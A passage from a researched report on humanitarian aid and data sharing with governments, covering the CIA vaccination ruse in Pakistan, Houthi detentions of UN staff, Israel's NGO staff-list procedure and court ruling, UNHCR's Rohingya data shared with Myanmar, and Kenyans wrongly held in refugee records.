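In Pakistan, by contrast, the CIA did use health work as a cover for spying. In 2010 it began to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as a way to collect DNA from children in the compound. Afridi hired low-ranking health workers who did not know the campaign's purpose. They began in a poor neighbourhood in March 2011 and then moved to the compound's suburb. It remains unclear whether they obtained any DNA there. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and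 *The Guardian* revealed the ruse on 11 July.

The Pakistani Taliban had claimed for years that vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. They now accused vaccinators of spying as well, and could cite a real case. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, measured the effect on vaccination using government household survey data on 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. To avoid relying on parents' memories, they counted a dose only if the interviewer had seen it recorded on the child's vaccination card.

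Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann expected the news to do more damage in districts sympathetic to the Taliban, and they measured that sympathy by the 2008 vote for a coalition of Islamist parties. Children born after July 2011 had lived their whole lives since the news came out, while the parents of children born well before it had mostly already decided about first doses. The researchers tested whether vaccination fell more between the older and younger children in districts with strong Islamist support than in others. Because they compared changes, a district that had always vaccinated fewer children would not distort the result.

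Vaccination did fall more in those districts. For each standard deviation of extra Islamist support, a measure of how much districts typically differ, the share of children with a first dose fell by 5.8 percentage points for the polio vaccine and by 5.4 points for both the measles vaccine and the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine. These were declines of 12 to 20 percent relative to average vaccination rates. In the version that Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann published in a journal in 2022, the headline result is that vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in districts near the top of the range of Islamist support relative to districts near the bottom.

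A loss of trust explains the fall in vaccination better than the obvious alternative, that vaccinators stopped visiting dangerous districts. According to official records, the Islamist districts did not have fewer polio drives, and the killing of vaccinators began in July 2012, when the last children in the sample were being born. Parents in those districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal health worker. First doses against polio and against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus fell about three points more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccine would sterilise girls.

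The study measures differences between districts, so it cannot show how far vaccination fell across Pakistan as a whole. The effects were concentrated where many people distrusted or ignored the mainstream media, which suggests that the Taliban's campaign mattered at least as much as the news. The estimate for polio is less reliable than those for vaccination. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found about 0.8 extra cases per district for each standard deviation of Islamist support, almost as many as the average district had in total. But they had data for only four years, including 2014, after the attacks on health workers had begun.

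The CIA's ruse was a fake service rather than a case of data sharing, and no aid organisation gave the agency a database. But it shows how one team's breach can lead people to distrust thousands of vaccinators who had nothing to do with it. Children born after mid-2012 were less affected, possibly because vaccinators had started to work with religious leaders who endorsed the vaccines. After the deans of twelve American public health schools protested, the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

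### Detentions in Yemen

The Houthis have accused far more aid workers of spying. On 31 May 2024 they began raids in which, according to Human Rights Watch, they detained 13 UN employees and at least 50 staff of Yemeni and international civil society organisations. They have detained dozens more since then and released very few. In February 2026 they held 73 UN staff, all Yemenis. Late that November the figure was around 70, according to Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026), and some detainees had been in custody for years. The total, including NGO workers and others, is believed to exceed 100.

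Two UN employees have died in Houthi custody. The first, a WFP employee, died in February 2025. Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026) describes the second, Mohammad el Shami, as reportedly among those seized in the first raids. The Houthis released el Shami's body in late October 2026, about a month after the death, according to the family. The UN has asked for an independent investigation and says the circumstances raise serious concerns about ill-treatment.

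The Houthis have also begun prosecutions, referring three UN employees to a special criminal court in December 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026) reports that the Houthis sent at least six more detainees to the special prosecutors in August 2026, including a UN employee, a UN consultant and three people who had worked with NGOs. The UN maintains that its staff are immune from prosecution for their official work, even in their own country. In a statement published by the office of its envoy for Yemen (OSESGY, 2025), the UN called on the Houthis to withdraw the first referrals.

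The Houthi accusation closely follows the neutrality argument. In August 2025 an Israeli air strike killed the Houthi prime minister and several other ministers, and a new wave of arrests began within days. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Rejects Houthi Accusations of 'Espionage' against its Staff in Yemen* reports that in October the Houthi leader, Abdulmalik al-Houthi, accused UN staff of spying for the United States and Israel. The UN's spokesman, quoted in Arab News' *UN rejects Houthi espionage allegations as 'disturbing' and dangerous* (2025), rejected any suggestion that UN personnel or operations in Yemen had taken part in espionage.

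The Houthis have offered little credible evidence of espionage. In 2024 they released videos in which detainees confessed to spying. Some families told Human Rights Watch that the authorities had forced their relatives to make such videos and denied them lawyers, and several human rights groups have documented the Houthis' use of torture to obtain confessions. The suspicion may be partly sincere. Houthi leaders already suspected WFP of intelligence work during the 2019 dispute over biometric registration, and the recent air strike that killed Houthi ministers gave the movement reason to wonder who had revealed their location. But detainees are also useful for bargaining and for frightening critics, and it is hard to tell from outside how far the Houthis are acting out of fear and how far because the detentions are useful.

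The harm to aid is clearer. In December 2025, when the number of UN detainees had reached 69, the UN said the detentions made its aid deliveries in Houthi areas "untenable" and affected millions of people (Nichols, 2025). WFP then ended its work in the north. Cuts in donor funding, especially American funding, have also reduced aid, so the detentions are not the cause of all the hunger there.

Leaving the north may itself make the UN look less neutral. WFP expanded its response when the Houthis advanced along the Red Sea coast in September 2026 and drove tens of thousands of people from their homes (Slodkowski, 2026, *World Food Programme ramps up response in Yemen as hunger fears escalate*). By late November the renewed fighting had displaced more than 364,000 people. If most of WFP's food now goes to people on the government's side of the front, the Houthis can cite that as proof of bias,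 although WFP left because of arrests the Houthis made.

### Does aid need neutrality?

Not all humanitarians think neutrality is worth protecting. Hugo Slim, a scholar of humanitarian ethics and former head of policy at the ICRC, argued in *You Don't Have to Be Neutral to Be a Good Humanitarian* (The New Humanitarian, 2020) that people can take sides and still do good humanitarian work. He sees neutrality as a useful method for some organisations, above all the ICRC, but not a moral duty for everyone who relieves suffering. He later wrote about people who combine relief with resistance, such as volunteers in Myanmar who oppose the military junta and feed the people it has displaced.

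The Geneva Conventions give Slim some support. Common Article 3, which applies to civil wars, allows "an impartial humanitarian body, such as the ICRC" to offer its services to the parties, and does not mention neutrality. A group that openly supports one side can still treat wounded enemies according to need. Slim's position is also honest, since many organisations that call themselves neutral depend on money from governments involved in the war.

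Accepting Slim's view would not make it safe to share data, however. A volunteer medic in Myanmar has good reason to hide patients' names from the junta, and would have more to fear from a leak than a neutral organisation would. Giving the names to the resistance could also do harm, because a wounded soldier will not go to a clinic that reports soldiers to their enemies. Impartiality and the safety of patients therefore still require confidentiality. A group that takes sides no longer has to persuade both sides that it favours neither, but it loses access to people on the other side. That is a reasonable choice for a village network but a poor one for an organisation that visits prisoners in both armies' jails.

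The other, practical objection is that an organisation gives up little by abandoning neutrality if neutrality no longer protects aid workers. The UN counted 383 aid workers killed in 2024, about 180 of them in Gaza, the most in any year up to then. Strict neutrality has not made the ICRC safe either. Gunmen murdered six of its staff in a hospital in Chechnya in 1996, and a suicide bomber attacked its Baghdad headquarters in 2003.

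These deaths show that neutrality is not enough to protect aid workers, but not that it has no effect. The totals depend on how many aid workers are in danger and on how the parties fight. A bomb that hits a crowded neighbourhood kills neutral and partisan aid workers alike, and no data policy can prevent that. Refusing to supply information addresses a narrower risk, that someone will single out an aid worker as an informant. Measuring the effect of refusing would require comparing organisations that shared data with others that refused in the same war. The cases from Sudan and Yemen don't allow that comparison, because both governments accused organisations without establishing what any of them had shared.

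The war in Gaza provides better evidence that neutrality still has practical uses. After October 2023, Hamas did not let the ICRC visit the hostages it held in Gaza, and Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees. Many people on both sides accused the ICRC of favouring the other. Yet when Israel and Hamas exchanged hostages and prisoners, both relied on the ICRC to carry them across the lines.

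## What happened when Israel made staff lists a condition of aid work?

During the war in Gaza, Israel published a procedure demanding staff data from aid organisations, and some of them challenged the demand in court. The demand did not concern beneficiary data, such as the Gaza household records that a cyber-attack on WFP exposed in May 2026.

### The procedure of March 2025

For years, foreign NGOs working with Palestinians registered with Israel's welfare ministry and needed its recommendation to get visas for international staff. Israel suspended this system after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In December 2024 the cabinet gave responsibility for registration to a committee led by the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs and Combating Antisemitism. Its members include the Shin Bet security service, the police and the Defence Ministry. The ministry published the new procedure on 9 March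 2025, and the High Court later described how it works in *High Court of Justice 69668-02-26 AIDA The Association of International Development Agencies* (2026).

An organisation must register before it can ask for visa recommendations for its foreign employees. To register, it must list every employee involved in managing or carrying out its work plan, with full names, contact details, and passport numbers for foreigners or identity numbers for Palestinians. It must also name the groups it works with and, unless it works only in Gaza, show that the Palestinian Authority has approved it.

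Other parts of the procedure require more, including CVs, certificates of good conduct, and details of spouses and children, according to *Concerns on Israel's registration requirements imposed on NGOs* (Talus, 2026). This is a letter to the European Commission from Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together Europe's privacy regulators. The clause Talus cites for these demands covers the visa stage. Organisations must also name their donors, with the amounts given and "background information" that the procedure does not define.

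Even if an organisation's application is complete, the committee can refuse to register it if it has a reasonable basis to believe that the organisation denies Israel's existence as a Jewish and democratic state, incites racism, supports armed struggle against Israel or has ties to a terrorist group. Hasson (2026), in *High Court upholds rules requiring Gaza, West Bank aid groups*, lists further grounds for refusal: denial of the Holocaust or the October 7 atrocities, active "delegitimization" of Israel, and calls for a boycott within the past seven years, whether by the organisation or by its staff. Adalah's *Palestinian NGOs in Israel*, a statement by a dozen Palestinian civil society groups, also includes support for international legal action among the grounds.

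Some of these grounds concern opinions. A staff list makes the boycott rule much easier to enforce, because officials can use the names to search for what each employee has posted online.

### Israel's case for screening

COGAT, the Defence Ministry body responsible for civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, said the new process would stop Hamas from infiltrating aid organisations and using them as a disguise. Hamas had governed Gaza since 2007, so every NGO there had to deal with it and hire from a population in which many people worked for its government. An organisation could easily employ a Hamas member without knowing.

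NGO Monitor, an Israeli research group that persistently criticises NGOs, has published what it says is evidence from Hamas Interior Ministry documents taken from Gaza. According to JNS's *Israel rejects European criticism of tougher Gaza NGO vetting*, Hamas made NGOs appoint local people approved by the ministry, known as "guarantors", as directors or deputy directors. A document from December 2022 identified at least ten of them as Hamas members, supporters or employees of Hamas-linked authorities. If the documents are genuine, Hamas was itself compromising these organisations' independence. But ten cases are far too few to support NGO Monitor's claim that Hamas had operatives in senior posts inside every NGO. The documents also concern managers, so they are a better argument for checking directors than for collecting every nurse's and driver's phone number.

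Israel's best-known individual case is that of Fadi al-Wadiya, an MSF employee whom Israeli forces killed in 2024. The army then released photographs of him in the uniform of Palestinian Islamic Jihad and described him as a rocket specialist. According to JNS's *High Court rejects challenge to Israel's aid organization vetting system*, MSF confirmed that it had employed him but denied that he was a terrorist. If the army was right, MSF's own checks had failed.

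The Foreign Ministry also cited an American report linking 101 employees of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, to Hamas or the October 7 attack. The report is not directly relevant to the procedure, which covers NGOs, not UN agencies.

### Who refused and who complied

On 30 December 2025, after extending the deadline once, Israel notified 37 organisations that their old registrations would expire the next day. They had 60 days to stop work and withdraw their staff, but could still register if they completed their applications.

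The organisations' first concern was safety. MSF counted 1,700 health workers killed since October 2023, including 15 of its own staff. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Israeli attacks in Gaza had killed 543 aid workers by September 2025. These deaths don't prove that a list would make the work more dangerous. Human Rights Watch also found that Israeli forces had struck eight aid-worker sites whose coordinates the organisations had given them. Sharing the coordinates did not protect those sites, but the strikes don't show that sharing them caused the attacks.

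Israel controls the Palestinian population registry, so it would learn little from names and identity numbers alone. The list would add each person's employer and phone number. A phone can be used to locate its owner, and the press has reported that the Israeli army uses AI systems to help choose targets. But the organisations cited no case in which a list submitted under this procedure had led to a death or an arrest.

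Aid organisations also objected on principle. An Oxfam spokesperson said in January 2026, "We will not transfer sensitive personal data to a party to the conflict". Norwegian Refugee Council's *Humanitarian organisations petition Israeli High Court as closure deadline approaches* (2026) summarises their legal argument that the demand would turn them into an information-gathering arm of one side. The organisations offered alternatives, such as independent sanctions screening and donor-audited vetting systems, but said they had received no substantive reply.

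The government told the court that by 26 February at least 41 other organisations, 14 of them from EU countries, had handed over some or all of the staff information. The judges did not name them or record why they complied. The organisations had a strong practical incentive, because Israel controls every route into Gaza and the West Bank, and an organisation needs registration to apply for visas and bring in supplies. Those based outside the EU may also have worried less about European privacy law. But Human Rights Watch counted only 27 approved organisations at the end of February, so at least 14 had given Israel some staff data without yet receiving registration.

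The government's published totals do not add up. The Jerusalem Post and JNS both reported that organisations had submitted 129 applications by March 2026. The committee had approved 30, refused 19 and was reviewing 47, while 34 organisations had not begun the process. These figures add up to 130, but the 34 organisations that had not begun the process cannot have applied. The other three figures add up to 96, which leaves 33 applications unexplained. The 30 approvals are consistent with the 27 a few weeks earlier.

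### MSF's conditional offer

MSF did not refuse outright. On 23 January 2026 it told the Israeli authorities that, as an exceptional measure, it was prepared to share a defined list of Palestinian and international staff names. It had consulted its Palestinian employees and said it would not share anyone's details without that person's express agreement. In return, it wanted Israel to guarantee that:

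- Israel would use the information only for its stated administrative purpose, and sharing it would not put staff at risk;
- MSF would keep full authority over staffing and over the management of its medical supplies;
- communications that defamed MSF and endangered its staff would stop.

On 30 January MSF withdrew the offer. It said it had been unable to engage the authorities on these assurances and had not shared any staff information.

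Israel had promised all applicants that it would store and process the data under its privacy law, but that would not have met MSF's first condition. Israel's stated purpose was security screening, so even a promise to use the names only for that purpose would have let the security services compare them with their own files. MSF would also have had no way to check whether officials kept the promise.

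MSF's staffing condition conflicted with the purpose of the list. If the committee had identified a surgeon as a Hamas member, Israel would have expected MSF to dismiss the surgeon or lose its registration, but MSF wanted to make that decision itself. The request to end the public accusations addressed a danger separate from data sharing, because an official who calls MSF a cover for terrorism endangers its employees whether or not their names are on a list.

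Individual staff could not easily give free consent either. The committee considers only complete applications, so if a nurse had refused, MSF would have had to file an incomplete list or take the nurse off the work. The nurse would also have known that refusing might close the clinic. Israel's High Court later accepted that this kind of pressure makes consent given to an employer suspect.

MSF's offer suggests that conditions on sharing have little effect if the other side does not need an agreement. Israel could let the registration lapse, and patients would suffer most of the harm. The offer also set MSF apart from Oxfam. If giving names to a party to a conflict always breaches neutrality, no assurance can make it acceptable, but MSF had treated the list as a risk that the right terms might reduce. After the March court hearing, MSF still said only that it would not share a list of its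 Palestinian staff "without the necessary assurances".

### The freeze and the hearing

In late February the Association of International Development Agencies (AIDA), an umbrella group for nearly 100 organisations, petitioned the High Court with eighteen organisations, four of them national sections of MSF. CARE filed a separate petition. On 27 February a judge froze the ban. According to The National's *Israeli court grants 'temporary injunction' to delay West Bank and Gaza ban* (2026), the order let all 37 organisations continue their work.

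In practice the order left existing restrictions in place. Low (2026), speaking for the Norwegian Refugee Council in *Palestine*, said the freeze did not restore visas or reopen access. MSF had been unable to bring supplies or international staff into Gaza since 1 January, and its last international staff had left Gaza and the West Bank the day before the order. Dawn's *Israel defying court ruling on Gaza aid access, says NGO* quotes the Danish Refugee Council's director for the Palestinian territories as saying that Israel was still rejecting both staff and supplies.

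At the hearing on 23 March, the judges suggested dismissing the petitions and giving the organisations more time to supply their lists. The organisations refused. AIDA (2026) explained that the court had limited the argument to data privacy and excluded discussion of Israel's duties as an occupying power. AIDA also objected that the state wanted data on all staff in Gaza and the West Bank, including those with no reason to enter Israel.

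### The ruling of 19 May 2026

The three judges unanimously rejected the petitions. They criticised the organisations for waiting until days before the deadline to challenge a procedure that was almost a year old, and for raising their main argument about legal authority just before the hearing.

Under that argument, a government cannot infringe the right to privacy without explicit legislation, and the procedure rested only on a cabinet decision. Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz, who wrote the ruling, found the authority in the law on entry to Israel, which gives the interior minister wide discretion over foreigners. To decide whether to admit an organisation's foreign staff, the state must know what kind of organisation it is, and employing a terrorist would be evidence of that. This reasoning explains why the state might want Palestinian names, but it uses a power over foreigners at the border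 to justify collecting data on people who may never cross it.

The ruling limited that power, though press reports mostly missed this. Israel's High Court of Justice agreed with the petitioners that the state has no legal basis for barring them from employing local Palestinians in Palestinian Authority areas, or for restricting those employees' movements. An organisation that loses its registration loses its visas and access to the crossings but continues to exist. The notices of 30 December, which had ordered the organisations to stop work, could not extend the committee's powers to Palestinian staff.

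The organisations had argued that their own interviews, background checks and searches of UN and EU sanctions lists would screen staff adequately with less harm to privacy. The judges replied that security screening is a core power of the state, and that searches of public databases cannot match the state's own checks. Their point about effectiveness is hard to dispute, because Israel's intelligence files contain names that are on no public list. But those files are also why employees fear having their names given to Israel.

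The court found the intrusion proportionate because the list contains only basic identifying details, not sensitive data on health, religion or politics. It also relied on supervision by Israel's privacy regulator, although the ministry was still registering the database. The judgment gives no example of an NGO employee who worked for Hamas. Its main evidence that the danger was real is an earlier ruling about armed groups trying to seize aid shipments, which is a different problem from infiltration of staff.

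The petitioners based their neutrality argument on Article 63 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which bars an occupying power from demanding changes to the staff of relief societies that would harm their work. The judges held that asking for names is not the same as demanding changes, and that nothing supported the claim that one would lead to the other. They added that checking for abuse serves neutrality. This is a fair point, since a Hamas fighter on the payroll does compromise an organisation. But Israel, which does the checking, is the opposing side in the war, and the judges did not address how Palestinians might regard an organisation that had given it the names.

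### Did European law forbid the lists?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data abroad and requires an organisation to have a legal basis for disclosing it to anyone. An adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does, satisfies the rules on transfers. Israel has had one since 2011, and the Commission reaffirmed it in 2024.

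The organisations argued that the decision did not cover these transfers because it applies to Israel's territory, not to Gaza or the West Bank. They also argued that it concerns automated processing, whereas people would do the vetting. They cited *Schrems II*, a 2020 case in which the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States, partly because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. AIDA added that under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order is not enough to justify a transfer.

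Israel's High Court of Justice called the conflict between the two legal systems "in essence, imaginary". It reasoned that the adequacy decision applied because the data would go straight to government computers inside Israel. If it does apply, the Article 48 argument is much weaker, because that article leaves other lawful routes for transfers open. For the legal basis, the judges cited GDPR provisions on public interest and national security. The Norwegian and Dutch regulators had found the demand excessive, but the judges said both had mixed up the basic staff list with the more detailed data required for visas. This criticism was fair, since the petitions challenged only the staff list.

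The court's public interest argument was weaker. Under Articles 6(3) and 49(4) of the GDPR, EU or member state law must recognise the interest, so Israel's security needs do not automatically qualify. A European regulator could therefore accept that the adequacy decision covers the transfer and still find that an organisation had no right to disclose the names. The Israeli court's reading of the GDPR does not bind that regulator. Even a real conflict with the GDPR would not have helped the petitioners, because the judges said that European law could not constrain the Israeli government on national security.

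Only European institutions can settle the question. In the letter of 20 April, Talus asked the Commission whether it thought the adequacy decision covered such transfers and, if so, whether it planned to act. Talus warned that the procedure might undermine the GDPR's principles but did not say that compliance was illegal. Fines also remained a prediction, as the judges recorded no penalty against any of the 14 EU organisations that had supplied data.

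### After the deadline

The court gave the petitioners 30 days, until 18 June, to complete their applications. On 9 June, 21 countries and an EU commissioner urged Israel not to implement the rules in their current form (Spanish Foreign Ministry, *Joint statement on humanitarian access in Gaza and the registration law*, 2026). Israel rejected the criticism, saying that an average of 600 aid trucks a day had entered Gaza since the October 2025 ceasefire and that many international organisations were still distributing aid.

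Public reporting does not show which petitioners, if any, supplied their lists by the deadline. Hasson had expected most to refuse. Some organisations that had already lost registration were still working in Gaza through local staff. They could not import aid, so they had to buy goods there at soaring prices. MSF was relying on supplies it had saved, and its head of mission asked, in Al Arabiya's *Israel says top court upholds aid groups Gaza ban*, how it would restock. The organisations said that losing international oversight left them more exposed to local militias. If so, the policy was making it easier for armed groups to interfere with aid, which Israel had set out to prevent.

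The next court case concerned refusals on other grounds. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court urges international aid groups to withdraw registration petitions* describes a hearing on 20 July over petitions from Save the Children, AIDA, the Swedish charity Diakonia and the Italian charity CESVI. The state had refused to register Save the Children partly over statements that the state considered delegitimising, and partly over alleged links with Islamic Relief Worldwide, which Israel outlawed in 2014. Save the Children denied supporting Hamas and said it had not worked with Islamic Relief in Israel or the Palestinian territories since then. CESVI complained that the allegations against it had changed. In March the state had cited classified information about ties between CESVI and Hamas, but in April it cited only a concern that people linked to Hamas could exploit CESVI's work.

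The judges urged all the organisations to withdraw. One judge, Ruth Ronnen, told them to show harm to the people they helped, not just inconvenience to themselves. She also observed that "delegitimisation" is more open to dispute than a link to Hamas. Israel's refusals mean that an organisation can hand over its staff list and still fail to register. The ruling of 19 May mentions no duty to delete staff lists from organisations that Israel turns down.

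Even registered organisations may not get visas for their staff. In September Riad Othman of the German aid organisation medico international, which had supported the petition, said that Israel had stopped issuing humanitarian visas whether or not an organisation was registered. He added in the same interview, medico international's *NGOs in Palästina*, that no international NGO had since received visas for long-term staff.

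The dispute was still unresolved by November. *Israel Continues to Dismantle the Humanitarian System That Keeps Gaza Alive* (al-Rozzi, 2026) questioned whether the relief system could survive both Israel's restrictions and the post-war plans of the American-led Board of Peace. Fifty-three countries were pressing Israel's next government to let in more aid for the winter (Kossaify, 2026, *53 countries at UN urge incoming Israeli government to open up Gaza*). The new government could change the registration rules without going to parliament, since they rest on a cabinet decision.

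## What happened when aid agencies agreed to share data with governments?

Organisations that refused to give Israel their staff lists did so because of how they expected a government to use them. UN agencies did share data in Bangladesh, Kenya, Lebanon and Syria, where the consequences can be examined. In the first three countries, the cases involve UNHCR's refugee registers. In Syria, the UN gave warring parties the locations of hospitals, hoping this would stop them from bombing the hospitals.

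### The Rohingya registration in Bangladesh

In August 2017 Myanmar's military began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Bangladesh registered them itself that year and collected their biometric data. In November it signed an agreement with Myanmar on returning them, under which Bangladesh had to vet the refugees before Myanmar decided whom to accept. The process required details about each family and its home village that the first registration had not collected.

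UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and the two began jointly registering Rohingya refugees in June. Staff recorded each family's members, place of origin and relatives abroad, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. UNHCR gave much of this to the Bangladeshi government, which issued an identity card, the Smart Card, to refugees over 12. The card was valuable because most Rohingya had no papers showing where they came from, and they needed it to get food and health care. At UNHCR's urging, the card also carried a commitment by Bangladesh not to force its holder back to Myanmar.

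Bangladesh then sent Myanmar lists of at least 830,000 names. Bangladesh's foreign minister said the lists contained all the data the government had on each person, including biometrics. UNHCR says it did not help draw up the lists, but that the data in those sent from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration and was in non-digital form, such as images of thumbprints. That format makes a computer search slower but doesn't rule it out, since the images can be scanned.

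What the refugees knew about this is disputed. Human Rights Watch (2021) interviewed 24 of them between September 2020 and March 2021, along with 20 aid workers, journalists, lawyers and others who had observed or taken part in the registration. Of the 24, 23 had believed the registration was only a headcount and a way to get the Smart Card and services. The other, a man, said a UNHCR officer had asked whether he agreed to share his data with Myanmar. He agreed, saying, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card".

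One of the 23 refugees learned about the sharing from his receipt, which had a box showing whether Myanmar could have his data. On the way back to his tent, he saw that someone had marked "yes" without asking him. UNHCR printed the receipts only in English, which just three of the 24 refugees could read.

UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) gives a different account. It says staff counselled refugees in their own languages and asked separately whether their data could be shared with aid partners in Bangladesh and whether Bangladesh could share it with Myanmar. It also says staff confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature, and that families who refused received the same aid as everyone else. The interviewees told Human Rights Watch that they never signed a form.

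The interviews cannot show how common the problem was. The 24 people were far from a random sample, since Myanmar had cleared 21 of them for return, when by then it had accepted only about 42,000 people, or 5 percent of the names. The interviewees were also recalling a conversation from two years earlier. Still, it is hard to see how 23 of 24 people could have missed a question that staff asked every family twice. UNHCR could have helped to settle the matter by publishing the number of refusals, since a sizeable number would suggest that people knew they could say no. It said only that the vast majority had agreed, and conceded that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases.

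UNHCR's public statements at the time support the refugees' account. In September 2018 one of its registration officers told a Rohingya radio programme that the Smart Card had no association with repatriation. The officer said Bangladesh would share refugees' names and villages with Myanmar, but did not say why. In November, while refugees were protesting against the registration, another official told a news agency that the data collection was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later complained that it had been quoted selectively, and said its staff had always distinguished between checking who was eligible to return and returning anyone. The distinction is real, but few people hearing those statements would have understood it.

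UNHCR agreed to the lists to protect the Rohingya's right to return to Myanmar. Myanmar denies them citizenship, and a family that can't prove it lived there may never be allowed back, even if the country becomes safe. The lists were a way to get Myanmar to confirm where people had lived. Many Rohingya said they wanted to go home one day, and UNHCR argued that its involvement would help keep any returns voluntary.

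Human Rights Watch replied that under UNHCR's own guidelines, staff should not share information on individual cases with a refugee's country of origin. UNHCR's handbook also warns against linking registration for aid with registration for return, because people may think they must sign up for one to get the other. UNHCR said this rule didn't apply to eligibility checks. It had not carried out the full impact assessment that its data protection policy requires, though it did several smaller ones. Human Rights Watch found no sign that these covered Bangladesh's earlier forced returns of Rohingya, in 1978 and the 1990s.

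Much of the disagreement is about timing. Human Rights Watch wanted UNHCR to share a person's data with Myanmar only after that person had asked to return. This would have kept most of the 830,000 records in Bangladesh, but it would also have let Myanmar question everyone's origins later, when witnesses had died and villages had disappeared.

### What Myanmar did with the lists

The harm documented by 2021 was that refugees had become afraid and gone into hiding. All 21 refugees whom Myanmar had cleared for return said they left their huts and hid in other camps. Human Rights Watch tied the lists to UNHCR's data in 12 of these cases. One refugee said that Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze the family's hut if they did not leave for Myanmar. In November 2018, an aid worker saw camp leaders try and fail to round up cleared families and put them on buses. But Bangladesh had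 not forced any Rohingya in the camps to return. UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm from the data sharing, even though families had gone into hiding.

Myanmar has since checked about half of the names. BSS's *Myanmar starts confirming Rohingyas' eligibility for return with first list of 180,000* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Myanmar told Bangladesh that 180,000 people were eligible to return and that it was still examining the photographs and names of another 70,000. Associated Press' *Over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026) reports that Myanmar had checked 426,545 of the 828,824 names by the end of July 2026. It accepted 308,797 people as former residents of Rakhine, the western state most Rohingya come from. It could not verify 113,507 others, and it accused 4,241 of terrorist activities.

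UNHCR can point out that a government that calls the Rohingya "Bengalis", to imply that they are foreigners, has now confirmed that nearly 309,000 of them lived in Rakhine. But Myanmar made a negative or hostile finding against more than a quarter of the people it checked. It could cite its failure to verify 113,507 people as a reason to keep them out. The 4,241 would be in danger if they went back, because the state that drove them out has their names and, if Bangladesh's foreign minister was right, their biometric data. One refugee told Human Rights Watch in 2021 that his name had appeared on a Myanmar list of suspected militants. He feared that Myanmar had cleared him for return in order to arrest him.

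That danger remains hypothetical until people return. Myanmar says it will receive people once Rakhine is more stable, and Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh* (2026) also attributes the delay to insecurity. The Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group fighting the military, now controls much of the state, so the government that holds the lists could not protect many of the people it says it will accept.

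### Kenyan citizens in the refugee register

In Kenya, the refugee register harmed people who were not refugees. From 1991 UNHCR registered people fleeing Somalia on the Kenyan government's behalf, many of them in the Dadaab camps near the border, and from 2007 it also stored their fingerprints. During droughts, Kenyan Somalis who lived nearby registered too, because the camps had food. A man told Human Rights Watch (2025) that his parents took him there when he was eight, after their 50 cows had died. Four of the 16 people it interviewed had stayed in the camps for only a few days or hours. An estimated 40,000 Kenyans were entered in the refugee records, many of them as children.

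Kenyans must apply for a national identity card when they turn 18. Officials compare each applicant's details and fingerprints with the list of refugees and reject anyone who is on it. The computer identified these applicants correctly, but officials wrongly assumed that anyone who had once registered as a refugee must be a foreigner. False fingerprint matches are a separate risk of biometric searches.

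Without a national identity card, people couldn't open a bank account, buy a SIM card or legally take a job. One woman's school barred her from her final exams. One man finished a degree course but couldn't graduate because he needed an identity card to rent the gown. In May 2021 police stopped two people who were travelling to Nairobi to tell members of parliament about the problem, and held them overnight because they had no identity cards.

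It is less clear how far UNHCR's data caused this. In 2016 Kenya took over refugee registration, and UNHCR gave the government access to its registration system, including fingerprints. UNHCR did nothing further to tell the people affected about the handover. However, UNHCR says it had always referred new arrivals to Kenya's National Registration Bureau, which took its own fingerprints before issuing refugee papers. If so, the government already had the means to find these people. Fifteen of the 16 interviewees recalled only UNHCR staff registering them, but most were children at the time.

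The court record suggests that the trouble began before 2016. The High Court of Kenya's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025) cites a similar case from 2012 and mentions that the government started vetting affected people in 2015. The 2016 handover probably made the checks more complete but did not create them. UNHCR's larger part in the harm was registering Kenyans as refugees without finding out that they were Kenyan, and offering no procedure for leaving the register.

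Haki na Sheria, a rights group in the northern town of Garissa, sued in August 2021 together with three people who had been refused cards. The government argued that the three had caused the problem themselves by making a false claim, which is a crime. Judge John Onyiego accepted that they had lied about their status but found that hunger had left them no real choice. He ruled on 21 January 2025 that registering as a refugee does not cancel citizenship by birth. He gave the government 60 days to remove from the refugee database everyone it had already vetted and cleared, and six months to start vetting the rest. He refused to declare people citizens before they had been vetted.

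The petitioners lost their claim that UNHCR had breached its duty to do no harm by handing over their data without telling them or assessing the risks. The judge dealt with this claim in one paragraph, remarking that UNHCR and the refugee department were "like twin brothers or sisters" who share information for planning. The petitioners had not proved a specific breach of the constitution. The court had struck out an expert report from Privacy International because nobody had asked permission to file it, and UNHCR took no part in the case. The ruling is therefore weak authority for the idea that an agency may lawfully hand over such data.

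In a second ruling, on 17 July 2025, Onyiego held that children born in Kenya to one Kenyan parent are citizens, even if the other parent is a refugee or asylum seeker (Mwakilishi, *Kenyan High Court Upholds Citizenship Rights for Children of Mixed-Status Parents*, 2025).

More than a year after the deadline, many people were still waiting. Kenya's refugee commissioner told Okata (2026), in *Stateless at Home*, that the government had cleared at least 14,000 people since 2019 and had about 26,000 still to clear. The petitioners had told the court that roughly 19,000 people had been vetted and cleared in two counties alone, so the two sides may be counting different stages of the process. Being cleared does not guarantee a card. Adan Gure, who had registered in 2005 in the hope of joining his wife abroad, passed the vetting in 2020 and was told to expect a card within three months, but he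 still had none in April 2026.

### Syrian refugees in Lebanon

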